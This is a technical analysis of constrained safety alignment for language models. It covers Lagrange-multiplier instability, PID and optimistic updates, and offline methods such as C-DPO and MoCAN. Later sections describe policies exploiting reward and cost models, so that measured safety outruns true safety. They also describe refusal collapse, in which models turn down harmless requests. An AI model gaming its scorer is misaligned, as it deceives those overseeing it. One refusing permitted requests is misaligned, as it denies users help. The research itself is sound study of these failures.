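Real delays can be longer than one update. PPO limits how far the policy moves in each step, so it may need many steps to catch up with a new λ. The moving average adds to this, because an average over the last n batches is on average (n − 1)/2 batches old. The same algebra gives the limits for any fixed delay:

| Delay in updates | λ oscillates above η = | λ stops settling above η = |
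|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.15 |

These limits assume that a small increase in λ lowers the cost by the same amount, as it does near the toy solution. In general, they apply to η times the slope of the cost curve. For the closed-form policy π_λ, this slope is the variance of the cost across responses to a prompt, divided by β. With β = 0.1 instead of 1, the toy policy reacts ten times as strongly to λ, and every limit in the table falls by a factor of ten. Safe RLHF reduces this sensitivity somewhat because its drift penalty grows with λ. At λ = 1, the penalty is twice as strong, which halves the slope.

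The multiplier is harder to control when the drift penalty is weak or when the starting model, like Alpaca-7B, gives both very harmful and very safe answers to the same prompt.

### The logarithmic update in Safe RLHF

The logarithmic update in Safe RLHF has an effective step size of about α·λ². The second and third rounds used α = 0.04. At that value, when the cost is 2 points above the threshold, one update raises λ from 0.1 to about 0.101, from 1 to about 1.08, and from 5 to about 7.5.

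| λ | Effective step, α = 0.01 | Effective step, α = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 2.5 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1 |

The same α can therefore be stable for one problem and unstable for another. If the dangerous answer in the toy problem had a reward of 10 instead of 2, the right multiplier would be 5. With α = 0.04 and a one-step delay, λ would then be at the point where it stops settling.

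A persistent violation also makes λ grow faster with each update. Starting from 1, with the cost stuck 2 points above the threshold and α = 0.04, λ passes 5 on the eleventh update and 8,000 on the fifteenth. This is a good reason to cap λ, as the PKU-Alignment script does at 5, but training with that cap will never satisfy a constraint that needs a larger multiplier.

When λ is small, it changes slowly. For small steps, each update roughly subtracts α·J_C from 1/λ, so λ still accumulates past violations, but on a different scale. At a violation of 2, λ takes about 114 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1 with α = 0.04, and about 450 with α = 0.01. If the policy stays very safe for a long time, λ shrinks towards zero, and a later rise in harm can go almost unpenalized for hundreds of steps.

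### The Beaver-v1 training curve

Dai and colleagues plotted λ and the moving-average cost over about 300 steps of the first round of Safe RLHF, on axes from 0 to 6 for λ and from −6 to 2 for the cost. The run started at λ = 1 with α = 0.01 and a threshold of 0. According to the paper, the curves show λ falling as intended when the model satisfies the constraint, which avoids pushing safety further than necessary.

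The update rule limits how many times λ can swing in such a run. With α = 0.01, λ rises from 1 to 5 only after violations that add up to about 80 points, such as a cost 1 point too high for 80 steps. To return to 1, costs must fall below the threshold by the same total. A run of 300 steps therefore has room for only a few swings of this size, and a slow one might not finish.

A rise and fall in λ also doesn't prove oscillation. λ has to rise when training starts with a policy that is too harmful, and some overshoot on the way back is normal. Sustained oscillation would mean several cycles that don't shrink. The paper doesn't report the size or number of swings, and the curves come from one run, so we can't tell whether another seed would behave the same way.

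Adjusting λ at least did no obvious damage to the result. Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with their seven fixed weights on cost. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more favoured one goal at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

### What researchers have measured in language models

The most direct evidence of instability in a language model comes from Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. They trained the reproduced Alpaca-7B with the first-round Beaver reward and cost models, using PPO and a log-λ update. Primal-dual methods update a policy and its multipliers together. At the end of training, the model from the standard primal-dual run was less safe than the model from a run with their modified update.

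They chose the settings to make the standard method unstable. Their learning rate for λ was 0.5, 12.5 to 50 times the values in Safe RLHF. The policy's learning rate was about 5 times as high, and the critics' was 10 times as high. Under the Safe RLHF formula, a cost 2 points above the threshold would take λ from 1 to 2.7 in one update and to 41 in the next. The experiment therefore confirms that a 7-billion-parameter model can become unstable in this way, but it doesn't show how often this happens at normal settings. The published curves also show reward and constraint satisfaction, which poor policy learning could damage even if λ were stable.

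Other sources describe the problem but do not measure it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) lists training instability from multiplier updates as one of three weaknesses of Safe RLHF, citing a paper on reinforcement learning with safety constraints. The OmniSafe documentation lists overshoot among the problems with Lagrangian methods, but it is about control tasks and offers no experiment. Both claims are plausible given the mechanism.

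### Swings in simulated robot tasks

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, provide the most detailed measurements. They trained a simulated robot on four navigation tasks (Circle1, Goal1, Button1 and Push1). The robot moves in two dimensions, earns reward for the task and incurs a cost for unsafe behaviour, with a cost limit of 25. The researchers used PPO-Lagrangian with the plain additive update, a step size of 0.035 and a starting λ of 0.001.

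To find the best fixed multiplier, they trained agents at 25 values of λ per task, for 10 million time steps each, and averaged the results over 10 seeds. The best value differed between tasks, and performance dropped quickly on either side of it. The automatic update matched the best fixed value on Circle1 and Goal1 and earned more reward on Button1 and Push1, although training on Push1 had not fully converged. Agents with a fixed λ improved cautiously from the start, while agents with an automatic λ first learned to earn reward and then corrected their behaviour to meet the limit. Starting with a multiplier that is too low can therefore be useful, provided that exceeding the limit during training does no real damage.

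In a separate comparison with 6 seeds, λ oscillated noticeably under the additive update. The curves are smoothed averages across seeds, and averaging tends to cancel swings that occur at different times, so individual runs may have oscillated more.

The comparison was with a PI-controlled update, which adds a term for the current violation to the running sum. In the table, "violations" is the share of time steps above the limit after the agent first reached it, and "return" is total reward.

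| Task | Violations, additive | Violations, PI | Best return, additive | Best return, PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle1 | 44.7% | 17.3% | 46.99 | 47.82 |
| Goal1 | 47.3% | Never reached the limit | 18.76 | – |
| Button1 | 24.4% | 26.6% | 5.23 | 4.17 |
| Push1 | 20.8% | 2.2% | 3.04 | 3.63 |

λ was smoother with PI control on all four tasks, but violations were lower on only two. The violation rate is also a poor measure of oscillation. An agent that hovered just around the limit would violate it about half the time, even if λ barely moved.

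Another problem with the comparison is that the PI version's smoother curves may come more from its small step size than from the extra term. Its coefficient on the running sum was 0.0001, 350 times smaller than the step size of the additive update. By the published formulas, a cost 25 points above the limit would raise λ by 0.875 per update under the additive rule but by only 0.0025 through the running sum under PI control. At that rate, λ would need about 400 updates to rise by 1, which would also explain why PI control failed on Goal1. PI control did worse on Goal1 and Button1, the two tasks for which the researchers tested fixed multipliers up to 7.5 and 8, and better on the other two, where they tested none above 3.

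The mechanism carries over to language models, because the delay between λ and the policy exists there too. The numbers probably don't carry over, because the robot's policy network had two layers of 64 units, λ started near zero instead of at 1, and the update was additive instead of logarithmic.

The penalty for drifting from the reference model is an even more important difference. Spoor and colleagues found an almost linear relation between return and cost on their tasks. With a linear trade-off, the best policy jumps from one extreme to the other as λ passes a critical value, which makes oscillation hard to avoid. The drift penalty makes this change gradual, so language models should be easier to stabilise in this respect, unless β is very small.

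### PID control of the multiplier

The PI update in that study is a simplified version of a method by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. They pointed out that the usual multiplier update is what engineers call integral control, since it responds only to the accumulated error. Their PID update adds two terms:

λ = max(0, K_P·(current violation) + K_I·(sum of violations) + K_D·(recent increase in cost)).

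The proportional term, with weight K_P, shrinks as soon as the violation does, so λ starts to fall before the cost reaches the threshold. The derivative term, with weight K_D, raises λ early if the cost is climbing. Stooke and colleagues report that the method was less sensitive to settings and achieved the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks.

Later results are less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) compared it with an ordinary Lagrangian version of trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO, and found no significant difference even after considerable tuning. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, both methods had an average task score of 2.91. PID control had a lower average cost, 13.72 compared with 16.65, but a higher cost at the 99th percentile, 83 compared with 64. On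 another task, Reacher, none of the Lagrangian methods converged.

The toy problem suggests why the results vary. With a one-step delay and η = 0.5, the swings in λ shrink to 71% of their size at each update. Adding a proportional term with a weight of 0.12 lowers this to 64%, the best any proportional weight can achieve. A weight of 0.5 raises it to 88%, and a weight of 1 makes the swings grow. If η is above 1, no proportional term restores stability. The term helps more when the policy moves gradually towards its new target than when it responds in full after a fixed delay. So PID control can dampen oscillation, but only if its weights suit the delay, which a developer doesn't usually know in advance.

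### Optimistic updates

Li, Ju and Shroff start from a different weakness of many primal-dual methods. Theory guarantees only that the average of all policies visited during training approaches the solution. But a developer deploys a single policy, often the last one, which may be far from that average.

In their example, one player controls x and tries to maximize the product x·A·y, while the other controls y and tries to minimize it. If both take gradient steps of size α at the same time, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + α²σ²), where σ is the strength of the coupling between them. This factor is always above 1, so the players spiral outwards. With α·σ = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 139 steps.

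Constrained training of language models isn't quite this bad, because the drift penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model. The researchers therefore add a closer example with two responses, β = 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6, in which the standard method also fails to converge. Whether it fails depends on details of the update. In a linear approximation near the solution, using the type of policy step in their theory, the swings grow by about 2% per step if λ responds to the cost of the policy before its latest update. They shrink by about 1.5% per step if λ responds to the cost after that update. In the first case, a step size for λ below about 0.24 would also make them shrink. The published Safe RLHF formula uses the cost from before the policy update, but with much smaller steps.

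The optimistic method predicts where the policy and λ are heading and uses that prediction to update them. Li, Ju and Shroff prove that the last policy and multiplier converge to the solution at a geometric rate. The proof assumes that a strictly safe policy exists, that the scores are bounded, and that the reference model gives every response some minimum probability. It also allows any possible policy, including those a network can't represent. For a real network, they guarantee only that training ends up within some distance of the best policy the network can represent, and that distance depends on the errors in each update.

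In the language-model experiment, the policy update was ordinary PPO. The only optimistic part was the step for log λ, which replaced the current gradient g_t with

2g_t − g_(t−1) = g_t + (g_t − g_(t−1)).

This is the same as PI control applied to log λ with equal weights on the two terms. In the two-response example above, extrapolating λ alone turns the 2% growth into a decay of about 1%. In the toy problem with a full response after one step, however, equal weights of 0.5 slow the decay from 71% to 88%. The experiment used deliberately large steps, so it is still unclear whether the method improves on a standard run with well-chosen step sizes.

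### A fixed penalty instead of a multiplier

Pandit and colleagues remove the multiplier update altogether. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

E[r] − λ·max(E[c] − b, 0), with λ fixed.

The penalty applies only when the average cost is above the threshold b, so making a policy safer than required does not reduce the penalty further. This is an advantage over an ordinary fixed weight. In the toy problem, an ordinary weight of λ = 5 reduces the dangerous answer to about 0.03% of responses, far below what the constraint allows. With the new penalty, any λ of at least 1 gives the correct 50% mixture, so a developer does not need to find the exact multiplier.

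The paper proves that the best policy under this objective exceeds the threshold by at most ε if λ ≥ R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward. A policy with a larger violation incurs a penalty of more than R_max, so its total is negative, while a safe policy has no penalty. This assumes that the safe policy's reward is at least zero, but the paper's stated assumption allows negative rewards, in which case the proof needs λ ≥ 2R_max/ε. For example, with λ = 30 and rewards between −3 and 3, the guaranteed limit on the violation would be 0.2 instead of 0.1, on a cost scale from 0 to 1.

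The guarantee is also narrower than the word "certifiable" suggests. It covers the average cost, not the cost of each response, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge. It applies to the optimal policy, which PPO may not find, and to scores from a cost model that can be wrong. It leaves out the drift penalty used in training.

The policy could still oscillate even while λ stays constant. The penalty's gradient is at full strength just above the threshold and zero just below it, so updates near the threshold alternately push the policy towards safety and towards helpfulness. These pushes could be large if λ is large and the estimate of the average cost is noisy.

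The experiments provide stronger evidence that the finished models are safe than that training is stable. Pandit and colleagues compared a fixed λ of 30 with a multiplier that varied between 3 and 10. The varying multiplier brought nearly half of the unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) below the safety cut-off, while the fixed one brought all of them below it. They attribute the difference partly to changing multipliers being unstable. But the fixed multiplier was also at least three times as large, which could explain the result without any oscillation.

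The strong penalty also made many responses much less helpful. In theory this shouldn't happen, because the penalty disappears once the average cost is low enough. Either training had not reached the optimum, or the implementation penalised responses individually, which is stricter than the published objective. The researchers tested several values of λ and chose one for the main model, but concede that the right choice depends on the task. When human judges compared responses for harmlessness, they preferred CS-RLHF 677 times and Safe RLHF 455 times, with 40 ties. CS-RLHF also used a different cost model, though, and the researchers leave separating its effect from the penalty's to future work.

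## How do offline methods set the multiplier, and what if it is wrong?

In offline methods, the developer picks λ from a short list, computes it once from scored responses, or updates it between rounds of training. SafeDPO has no λ and relies on safety labels instead. If a fixed λ is wrong, the model ends up too harmful or too cautious, but training doesn't oscillate. The developer finds out only by measuring the finished model.

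### Picking λ from a list

With SACPO and fixed-λ PD-DPO, the developer chooses the multiplier. Du and colleagues criticise SACPO because the developer must know the right multiplier in advance, but their own fixed-λ version, which they ran with λ set to whole numbers from 1 to 4, has the same requirement.

Whole numbers can be a coarse grid for the multiplier λ. In the toy problem with a threshold of −0.5, the right value is about 1.55. The policy breaks the limit at λ = 1 and meets it with room to spare at λ = 2, but its average reward at λ = 2 is 0.24 instead of the 0.5 that the limit allows.

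Real models can be even more sensitive to λ. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* reports an average test cost of 12.45 for ordinary DPO (λ = 0), −0.58 for C-DPO at λ = 0.4 and −9.47 at λ = 1. The cost falls by about 33 points per unit of λ between 0 and 0.4, and by about 15 between 0.4 and 1. With a threshold of 0, the solution is near λ = 0.4, so a grid that starts at 1 would miss it.

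*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* proves bounds on how much reward and safety SACPO can lose. Both contain the factor exp(2Γ/β), where Γ includes the gap between the right λ and the one in use, multiplied by B, a limit on the size of the scores. With β = 0.1 and B = 1, a gap of 0.1 multiplies each bound by 7.4, and a gap of 0.5 multiplies it by about 22,000. Scores between −1 and 1 can't produce losses anywhere near that large, so the bounds quickly become uninformative as the gap grows. Even when λ and the learned scores are exactly right, the reward bound allows a loss of λ(B − b), where b is the minimum safety score, although the true loss is zero.

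The safety bound also assumes that the finished policy has passed a check against the learned safety scores. A policy trained with a λ that is much too low would normally fail this check, so in practice the protection comes from testing the model.

The SACPO paper gives two reasons for not adjusting λ during training: repeated policy optimisation takes too long, and measurements of a language model's performance are noisy. The first reason is fair, but the amount of noise depends on the sample size. C-DPO estimates the average cost from 4,000 responses, and individual costs have a spread of about 17 points. If that spread is a standard deviation, the sampling error is roughly 0.3 to 0.5 points, which changes λ by only 0.01 to 0.02 at C-DPO's learning rate. With P-SACPO, the developer still has to choose a mixing ratio and measure the result.

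### Small multipliers and the 1/λ factor

The second-stage loss of SACPO and PD-DPO divides by λ, which causes problems when λ is small. For one pair of responses, let D be how much the policy has shifted the log-probability difference in favour of the safer response, relative to the helpful policy π_r. The loss is −log σ(β·D/λ). Its slope at D = 0 has size β/(2λ), and the correct final value of D is λ/β times the difference in cost between the two responses.

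The table gives both quantities for β = 0.1 and a cost difference of 1.

| λ | Slope at the start | Correct final value of D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0125 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.1 |

As λ shrinks, the loss produces larger gradients and the policy has less far to move, so a learning rate that works at λ = 2 can overshoot at 0.01. The Adam optimizer rescales gradients, which largely removes the difference in their size, but the policy still has less far to move. Du and colleagues use fixed values of λ well away from this range. When the right λ is almost zero, the helpful policy already nearly meets the limit, and a developer can skip the second stage.

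C-DPO and MoCAN don't have this problem, because in those methods λ affects the labels and does not appear in the loss.

### Solving for λ before training

MoCAN calculates λ by minimising the dual function from the first section. With a threshold of 0, Huang and colleagues write it as an average over the reference model's responses:

g(λ) = β·E_x[log E_ref[exp((r − λc)/β)]].

E_ref averages over responses to one prompt, and E_x averages over prompts. The inner average equals the partition function Z_λ(x). Differentiating with respect to λ gives

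g′(λ) = −E_x[E_ref[c·exp((r − λc)/β)] / E_ref[exp((r − λc)/β)]].

The fraction is a weighted average cost, in which each reference response has weight exp((r − λc)/β). These are the same weights that turn π_ref into π_λ, so the slope is minus the expected cost of π_λ. Differentiating again gives

g″(λ) = E_x[variance of c under π_λ]/β.

A variance is never negative, so g is convex. If π_λ's answers to the same prompt vary in harmfulness for at least some prompts, the curvature is positive and at most one λ can minimize g. For a threshold b other than zero, g gains a term λb and its slope becomes b minus the expected cost.

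This is much easier than training a language model. The only unknown is λ, and the expected cost falls steadily as λ rises, so even repeatedly halving an interval would find the answer. The calculation could also overshoot if its steps were too large, but no model is training at that point, so the developer can rerun it with smaller steps.

To estimate the slope at a trial λ, MoCAN calculates a weight for each scored reference response, divides it by the total weight for that prompt, and takes the weighted average cost. If that average is above the threshold, MoCAN increases λ.

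Huang and colleagues tested eight safety margins between −1.4 and 5.4 points. The calculation predicted the trained models' safety gains well, and the models nearly satisfied the constraints. This is good evidence that the method works with a real network. But the predictions and the final scores came from the same cost model, so the test could not detect errors in that model.

PeCAN solves the same problem using its two early policies instead of the scores, so errors in those policies affect λ as well as the labels.

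### Why the estimate needs so many responses

The exponential weights can make a large sample behave like a tiny one. At β = 0.1, a response whose combined score is 1 point higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight. A larger λ has a similar effect because it magnifies differences in cost.

If r − λc is normally distributed across the responses to a prompt, with standard deviation s, then n weighted responses carry about as much information as n·exp(−s²/β²) unweighted ones when n is large. The 128 responses per prompt that MoCAN used would then be equivalent to about 47 unweighted responses when s equals β and about 2 when s is twice β.

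Averaging over many prompts reduces random noise, but it doesn't remove a bias towards large λ. Suppose the toy problem has many copies of the dangerous prompt and the threshold is −0.4, for which the right λ is 1.42. With two sampled responses per prompt, a quarter of the prompts have only dangerous answers, and no weighting can make those look safer, so the calculation uses a higher λ to compensate on the other prompts.

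| Responses per prompt | λ for a threshold of −0.4 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.10 |
| 4 | 1.57 |
| Unlimited | 1.42 |

At a threshold of −0.5, two responses per prompt aren't enough for any finite λ, although the true answer is 1.55.

Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the calculated λ was too large, especially for strict margins. The number of prompts mattered less, and about 600 were enough for reasonably large margins. A λ that is too large makes the model safer than required and less helpful.

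### When the cost model is wrong

An inaccurate cost model can cause the opposite error. Suppose it scores the dangerous answer A at 0.5 instead of 1 and the refusal B correctly at −1. The policy then gives A with probability σ(2 − 1.5λ), and its average cost under the model is 1.5·P(A) − 1. This reaches zero when P(A) = 2/3, at λ ≈ 0.87. The true average cost is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so the policy breaks the limit but appears to comply when measured with the cost model.

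PPO-Lagrangian would make the same mistake if it used the same cost model. Its multiplier would settle at 0.87, and its running average of the cost would be zero. Generating new responses doesn't help if the same faulty model scores them. Fresh human labels would help, and both PPO-Lagrangian and offline methods can use them.

Much of the damage here comes from the labels rather than from λ. If a developer used λ = 0.87 but ran the second stage of SACPO on accurate harm labels, the policy would give A 56% of the time and the true cost would be 0.13. MoCAN uses the cost model both to find λ and to label the pairs, so the cost model's error affects both.

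Huang and colleagues' margin constraint happens to remove the error in this example if the policy only has to be as safe as the reference model, because the cost model underestimates the harm of both. The calculated λ is then 1.33, and the policy correctly gives A half the time. With a positive margin, the same cost model would make the policy too cautious.

Their theorem on inaccurate models limits the constraint violation to a constant multiple of the cost model's error, but does not give the constant. It also assumes that the truly optimal policy meets the constraint when the inaccurate cost model scores it, an assumption that Du and colleagues call hard to verify.

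### Updating λ between training runs

C-DPO starts with λ = 0.5 and adds 0.04 times the measured violation to λ after each of its 15 rounds. According to the C-DPO paper, λ settled around 0.4 after several rounds, and the eighth and ninth rounds produced the best policies.

The reported costs suggest why this worked. When the policy adapts fully to each λ, the previous section's analysis applies with the delay set to zero, and λ settles if the step size times the slope of the cost curve is below 2. Here that product is between about 0.6 and 1.3, so λ might overshoot the solution but should still settle. By the same calculation, λ would stop settling once the step size passed a threshold somewhere between 0.06 and 0.14.

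Huang and colleagues point out that this update has no floor at zero. If the policy stays safe enough for long enough, λ can become negative, and the combined score r − λc would then reward harm.

Hard relabeling causes a more serious problem. C-DPO always prefers the response with the higher combined score, so in the toy problem the preferred response flips at exactly λ = 1. Every pair favours the dangerous answer at 0.99 and the refusal at 1.03. If each run trains to completion, raising λ from 0.99 to 1.03 changes the cost from +1 to −1, then a step of 0.04 returns λ to 0.99 and the cycle repeats indefinitely. λ barely moves, but the policy alternates between always answering and always refusing. C-DPO would return the policy that always refuses, because only that one meets the limit.

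Random labels, as in MoCAN, avoid the jump. With them, the policy gives A 50.5% of the time at λ = 0.99 and 48.5% at 1.03. Hard labels also cause a smaller jump on real datasets, because pairs flip at different values of λ and a small change in λ reverses only some of them.

Alternation can also correct for imperfect training, unlike a one-time calculation. MoCAN's dual function describes the optimal policy, which training may not reach. Suppose a network moves only 80% as far in log-odds as the closed form requires. In the toy problem with a threshold of −0.5, the calculated λ of 1.55 would then give a cost of −0.41, which breaks the limit. Measuring the trained policy's cost would reveal this, and raising λ to 1.69 would fix it.

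In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) address this gap with CAID, the multi-round successor to MoCAN. They argue that one-time methods do not find the best policy a language model's parameters can express, and that iterative primal-dual methods often fail to converge. CAID alternates between updating the policy to maximise the Lagrangian and correcting λ. C-DPO already did something similar, so the main addition is a theoretical analysis of the difference between an ideal policy and one that a network can represent. According to Du and colleagues, the guarantees assume that this difference is bounded and that the dual function is strongly convex.

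### The 20-step run of PD-DPO-adaLag

PD-DPO-adaLag updates λ during training instead of between complete runs. It starts λ at 2 and caps it at 10. Du and colleagues report that λ rose at first because the policy's cost was above the threshold, then fell once the cost dropped below it.

The settings could make training unstable. The learning rate for log λ is 0.5, the same as in the PPO experiment that Li, Ju and Shroff designed to be unstable. Du and colleagues built their code on the Safe RLHF codebase, and if it follows the published Safe RLHF formula, a violation of 1 point would raise λ from 2 to 5.4 in one update. The cost estimate also averages the latest 128 responses, which may span several steps. The run ends after 20 steps, too soon to tell whether the one rise and one fall are a normal correction or the first half of a larger swing.

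Du and colleagues also varied the threshold. The table gives average scores on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, with harmlessness converted back to cost.

| Threshold | Cost | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 |

Loosening the threshold made the model more helpful and more harmful, as expected. But if training had converged at each threshold, an increase of 0.2 in the threshold should have raised the cost by about 0.2, and the cost rose by 8.1. Part of the discrepancy may come from using different cost models in training and evaluation, but their scales would have to differ about fortyfold to explain all of it. More likely, small changes in the threshold made λ follow different paths, and training stopped before λ settled.

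The results also conflict with the rest of the paper. Du and colleagues chose 1.495 as the best compromise and report that PD-DPO-adaLag clearly outperforms P-SACPO, which they rate as comparable to fixed-λ PD-DPO. But on the same test, their fixed-λ model at λ = 3 had a cost of −10.60 and a helpfulness of 0.14, both better than the model at 1.495. They don't explain this, so the threshold study is weak evidence for anything beyond the direction of the effect.

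Neither the C-DPO paper nor Du and colleagues describe sustained oscillation in their λ curves. This is only weak evidence against oscillation, because one curve has 15 updates and the other covers 20 training steps. In SACPO, MoCAN and fixed-λ PD-DPO, λ stays constant during training, so it can't oscillate.

### Using safety labels instead of λ

SafeDPO has no multiplier, but it still has to trade off helpfulness against harm. Its swapping rule favours the refusal in every toy pair only if the safety labels are always right, and real annotators are less consistent than that. In Du and colleagues' model, an annotator marks a response unsafe with probability σ(c), which is 73% for A and 27% for B.

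Under that model, A starts as the preferred response in 88% of pairs. The rule swaps such a pair only when the annotator marks A as unsafe and B as safe, which happens 53% of the time. After a few swaps in the other direction, A is preferred in 42% of pairs, and DPO would settle on a policy that gives A, the dangerous answer, 42% of the time. With more consistent labels, that figure would fall towards zero, even though the responses would be just as harmful as before. So the balance that λ sets in the other methods depends here on how reliably annotators apply the safety labels.

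## What makes reward or response quality collapse during training?

A policy's answers can get worse while its learned scores rise or its loss falls. In PPO-Lagrangian, the policy can exploit mistakes in the reward and cost models. In offline methods, a DPO loss can make good responses less likely along with bad ones. Both approaches can also produce a policy that refuses too often.

These are different failures, and a test for one can miss the others:

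- Over-optimisation, or reward hacking, means that the learned scores keep improving while the true quality of the responses falls. Revealing it takes a judge that played no part in training.
- Refusal collapse means that the policy turns down harmless requests as well as harmful ones. It shows up on harmless prompts that sound dangerous.
- Degeneration means that the policy loses fluency or variety. Safety tests can miss it, because garbled text is rarely harmful.

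### Exploiting two scores at once

PPO-Lagrangian makes responses with a high r − λc more likely, whether or not the scores are accurate. Over time the policy shifts toward responses whose helpfulness the reward model overestimates and whose harm the cost model underestimates.

The larger the cost model's errors, the less of the measured safety improvement is real. Suppose true costs vary across the reference model's responses with variance 4, and the cost model's errors have variance 1. If both are normally distributed and independent of each other and of the reward scores, the closed-form policy lowers the true cost by 4 points for every 5 points it lowers the measured cost. With a starting cost of 5 and a threshold of 0, λ would settle when the measured cost is 0 and the true cost is still 1.

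In this calculation, quality improves more slowly than the scores but never falls. It would fall only if the errors grew as the policy moved away from the labelled responses. Dai and colleagues warn of this, because a learned model predicts correctly only within a certain range.

The multiplier can hide the problem. In the toy problem, suppose that every dangerous answer opened with an apology and the cost model scored it at −2 instead of 1. The measured cost would be below the threshold at any λ, so λ would fall towards zero and the policy would give the dangerous answer 88% of the time. The measured average cost would be −1.88, while the true average would be 0.76.

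Beaver-v1 gave roughly this kind of response when a researcher asked for the ideal murder weapon. It refused, described suitable weapons, then refused again. Dai and colleagues regard such answers as an intermediate state toward a model that is both helpful and harmless. The answers may also score fairly well with both the reward and cost models, but the paper doesn't give their scores.

Costs with no lower limit make the averaging easier to exploit, because one response scored at −9 offsets nine scored at +1. The CS-RLHF cost model of Pandit and colleagues avoids this by keeping costs between 0 and 1. If the average cost is 0.1, at most a fifth of responses can score above 0.5.

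### Choosing a checkpoint before quality falls

Dai and colleagues guarded against over-optimisation by choosing among checkpoints (policies saved during a run) using human ratings and the unified reward and cost models trained on all three rounds. Only the checkpoints that did well went on to the full evaluation by GPT-4 and human judges.

The human ratings are a more reliable check than the unified models. On held-out pairs, the unified reward model ranked helpfulness correctly 73.95% of the time and the unified cost model ranked harm correctly 70.44% of the time, both below the 75% that the team usually considered acceptable for the models used in training. The unified models were also trained partly on the same data as each round's own models, so they may share some of those models' mistakes.

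From the second round on, the team also added a small penalty on the squared scores when training the reward and cost models. The penalty keeps scores closer to zero, which should limit how much the policy can gain from a single extreme scoring mistake.

Selecting checkpoints makes collapse harder to see in published results, because a run that peaked early and then deteriorated can look as good as one that stayed at its peak. Dai and colleagues don't plot human-rated quality over the course of a run. They support their warning by citing *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of training without a safety constraint. The warning is credible, but it isn't a measurement of collapse in PPO-Lagrangian.

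### What the drift penalty and the PTX loss prevent

The drift penalty discourages unnatural text by lowering the reward for tokens that the policy favors more than the reference model does. If the policy gives a token a 50% chance and the reference model gives it 1%, then at β = 0.1 the penalty for choosing that token is 0.1 × ln 50, or about 0.39 reward points. A hundred such tokens lose 39 points, so long stretches of gibberish rarely increase the total reward. A ten-token stock phrase loses only 3.9 points, which a large scoring mistake could offset.

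The PTX loss does not depend on the learned scores, so it would rise if the policy stopped answering everyday questions, even if the policy scored well. It provides less guidance on borderline safety questions because Alpaca is a general instruction dataset.

Dai and colleagues didn't test either term by removing it, so each term's effect in Safe RLHF is inferred from how it works. They also sampled training responses with a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. This could hide a policy's tendency to repeat itself until someone generates text without the penalty.

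### How PPO-Lagrangian can retreat into refusals

Training pushes the policy towards refusals when cost outweighs reward for a long time. This can happen temporarily if λ overshoots, or permanently if no policy can meet the cost threshold. In the toy problem, a refusal has a cost of −1, so no policy can meet a threshold of −1.5 on average cost. λ would then rise without limit, and the weight on reward in the policy update would shrink towards zero.

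The drift penalty does little to stop the policy from refusing too often, because the reference model also produces refusals. If the reference model already refuses a type of request 20% of the time, a policy that always refuses in the same ways incurs a penalty of β·ln 5, which is 0.16 reward points at β = 0.1.

The best evidence from the Safe RLHF experiments is indirect. The runs with high fixed cost weights lost helpfulness, as expected, but they didn't update the multiplier. With the full method, human-rated helpfulness rose over the three rounds, so there was no general collapse. However, the evaluation didn't specifically test harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

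One published example suggests such a test would have been worthwhile. When asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, Beaver-v2 discussed entry standards and class sizes, while Beaver-v3 refused. Dai and colleagues present the refusal as an improvement, but a student preparing for a debate might find the earlier answer more useful.

### Can ranking make a safe response look unsafe?

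A cost model that gives harmless answers positive scores would also encourage refusals. Pandit and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF's cost model has a structural flaw that can produce such scores. Its loss ranks the two responses in every pair by harm, even if both are safe, which raises the score of the slightly more harmful one. Because five responses form ten pairs but have only five safety labels, they argue that the rankings can outweigh the labels and push a safe response's score above zero, and that the problem grows with the number of responses.

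This count doesn't match the loss Dai and colleagues published, which includes a safety-label term for each response in every pair. Five responses form 10 pairs, so they produce 20 label terms and 10 ranking terms. The ratio is two to one for any number of responses.

Let a be the more harmful of two safe responses and b the other, with cost scores c_a and c_b, where c_a is higher. The ranking term pushes c_a up with strength σ(c_b − c_a), which is less than one half. The label term pushes c_a down with strength σ(c_a), which is at least one half when c_a is zero or above. In that case, the update lowers c_a.

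The same applies to the highest-scoring of five safe responses, because each of its four pairings with the others pushes it down on net. Comparisons with unsafe responses push it down further, as long as annotators don't rank a safe response as more harmful than an unsafe one.

The objection would be partly valid if each label counted only once. If all five scores started at zero, the most harmful safe response's four rankings would push its score up with a strength of 2, while its label would push it down with a strength of 0.5. The score would first rise above zero. As further training widened the gaps between the scores, the push from the rankings would weaken and the label would bring the score back below zero.

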